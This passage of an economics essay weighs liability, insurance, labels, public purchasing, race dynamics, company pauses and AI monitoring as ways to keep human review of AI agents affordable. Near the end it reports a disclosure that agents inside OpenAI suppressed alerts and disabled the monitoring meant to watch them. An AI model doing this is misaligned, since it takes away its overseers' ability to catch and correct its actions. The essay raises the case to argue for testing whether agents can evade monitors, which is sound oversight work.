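A broad exclusion also removes any insurance reward for careful checking. If a policy excludes every loss "arising out of" AI, a payment that an employee checked for five minutes may be no better insured than one nobody checked. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, has called for a more nuanced approach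 and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His warning is reasonable, although brokers have a financial interest in arranging cover.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can pay for car crashes because most drivers don't crash on the same day, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. If one fault costs 5,000 clients $200,000 each, the insurer owes $1 billion at once. Kenneally's company says that standard cybersecurity precautions would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents, so insurers can't just reuse the questions they ask about hacking. Some start-ups see an opportunity, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025. It audits AI agents against its own standard and links insurance to the result. It is too early to know whether such policies make clients check more carefully.

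### Could customers pay for a check they can verify?

Patients in the tuberculosis study said they would pay about ¥23 a month for health workers to check the AI's results. In the payments example, customers who could identify the careful firm would save $2 per payment by choosing it, so a trustworthy label that cost less than that could keep the firm in business. An audit that costs $50,000 a year adds 5 cents per payment for a firm that handles a million payments a year, but $5 for one that handles 10,000, so small firms might need to share an auditor.

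Publishing how many planted errors the reviewers caught in an independent test would be more useful than a "Checked by a human" label, which Cigna's doctors could have put on every denial they signed.

Restaurant hygiene grades show how hard it is to tell whether a label works. Los Angeles restaurants began displaying grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found no such effect. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across Southern California before the grades began, and admissions then fell in neighboring counties too.

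Even an accurate label can't get customers to pay for a review that mainly protects other people. Cheaper automation may also make them less willing to pay for a review that protects them, because a $5 review looks expensive beside a $2 agent. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), 68% of participants said they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% said they would do so for a $125 calculator.

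### Governments as buyers

A government agency that buys an automated service can require human review in the contract and pay for it. If the cost of using an AI agent falls from $20 to $2 per payment, an agency that makes a million payments a year saves $18 million. Reviewing every payment would use $5 million of that. Cheaper automation makes oversight easier to afford, provided the agency doesn't have to return all the savings to the treasury. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, and agencies can pass such requirements on to their suppliers.

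If the agency awards the contract to the lowest bidder and requires only that a person review each case, the company with the most hurried reviewers will probably win. The agency could instead hold back part of the $5 million and pay it in proportion to the planted errors that reviewers catch. This still requires an agency that wants to find mistakes, unlike the department that ran Robodebt.

### Why competitors race

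Companies that would all prefer careful oversight may still abandon it for fear of falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" toward the rival.

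If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to overtake the leader. Winning at 0.3 is worth 0.3 to that team, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

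Having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. So can information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Agreements in which companies disclose what their models can do could therefore increase the danger, though disclosing their safety measures might reduce it.

The model assumes that one team wins everything and that only the fear of disaster holds teams back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reply that customers, courts and regulators also give companies reasons to be safe, although competition can weaken those reasons. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, share the benefits of cooperation, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little from cheating, and would all suffer if cooperation failed.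 Governments and companies can change these conditions, for example by doing safety research together and letting outsiders inspect their work.

### Promises and pauses

On November 9, 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties, so a company can do very little and still claim to comply. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which gives a slightly different list of signatories, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that did much more than the minimum would bear costs that those rivals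 avoid. The governments' promise may matter more, since they recognized a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

OpenAI has nevertheless taken expensive precautions on its own. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays" of the new security work. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

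These pauses show that competition doesn't force a leading company to ignore every danger, but they are weak evidence that companies will regulate themselves. Huo reports that Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, so the company already had legal reasons to be careful. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems, because pausing training may have freed some computing power when it was scarce. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, the shortage was so severe in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

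A pause also sets a company back further as AI progress gets faster. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a company that made no progress for 11 days would end up about 7% behind where it would have been. If progress were twice as fast, the same pause would leave it about 13% behind. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so its setback was probably smaller.

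Companies can withdraw their promises too. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It justified the change by pointing to what would happen if only one developer paused. By August the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out.

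Altman has discussed a coordinated pause with rivals, though competition law may limit what companies can agree to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help monitor them, alongside voluntary action. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A rule that also covered Google and Meta would remove the advantage of refusing to cooperate.

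### Cheaper oversight

Governments and companies can also make reviews cheaper. If software gathers the invoice, contract and past payments on one screen and cuts a review from five minutes to two, the cost falls from $5 to $2. Reviewing the better agent's payments is then worthwhile again, as long as the reviewer still catches as many errors. Companies may invest too little in such tools because rivals can copy the idea, which is a good argument for public research funding. A subsidy for each review could also work, but a company could collect it for reviews that nobody did carefully, the same kind of fraud that labels are open to.

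AI monitoring is another way to reduce the cost of oversight. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Automated systems examine the model's activity and alert staff to serious concerns. If the staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. If the same ratio held for business agents, monitoring would cost 40 cents for a $2 task and 4 cents for a 20-cent task, while a human reviewer would cost $5 for either.

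Such monitoring means people have fewer cases to review, but it fails if the agent can interfere with it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Spending on cheaper oversight should therefore include testing whether agents can evade it.

### What happens as automation gets cheaper

| Measure | How it supports oversight | Effect of cheaper automation |
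|---|---|---|
| Liability | Makes the company bear the harm to others | Unchanged for a solvent company, but weaker if more work moves to companies with few assets |
| Insurance | Rewards reviews with lower premiums | Probably weaker, because more clients depend on the same few models |
| Labels | Let customers find a careful company | Weaker, because the review becomes a larger share of the price |
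| Public purchasing | Pays for the review directly | Stronger, if the agency can spend its savings on reviews |
| Voluntary agreements | Reduce the advantage of being careless | Weaker, if cheaper AI speeds up research and makes delays more costly |
| Cheaper oversight | Lowers the cost of each review | Stronger where AI can do part of the checking reliably |

Some of these measures work only in combination. When the better agent handles payments, a company that bears a fifth of the harm gains 56 cents from a review, so it won't pay the $2 that the faster review costs. Full liability raises the gain to $2.80, which is still less than the $5 cost of the original review. With both full liability and the faster review, the company pays $2 to save $2.80, and its employees catch 14 of the 20 errors in every 10,000 payments.
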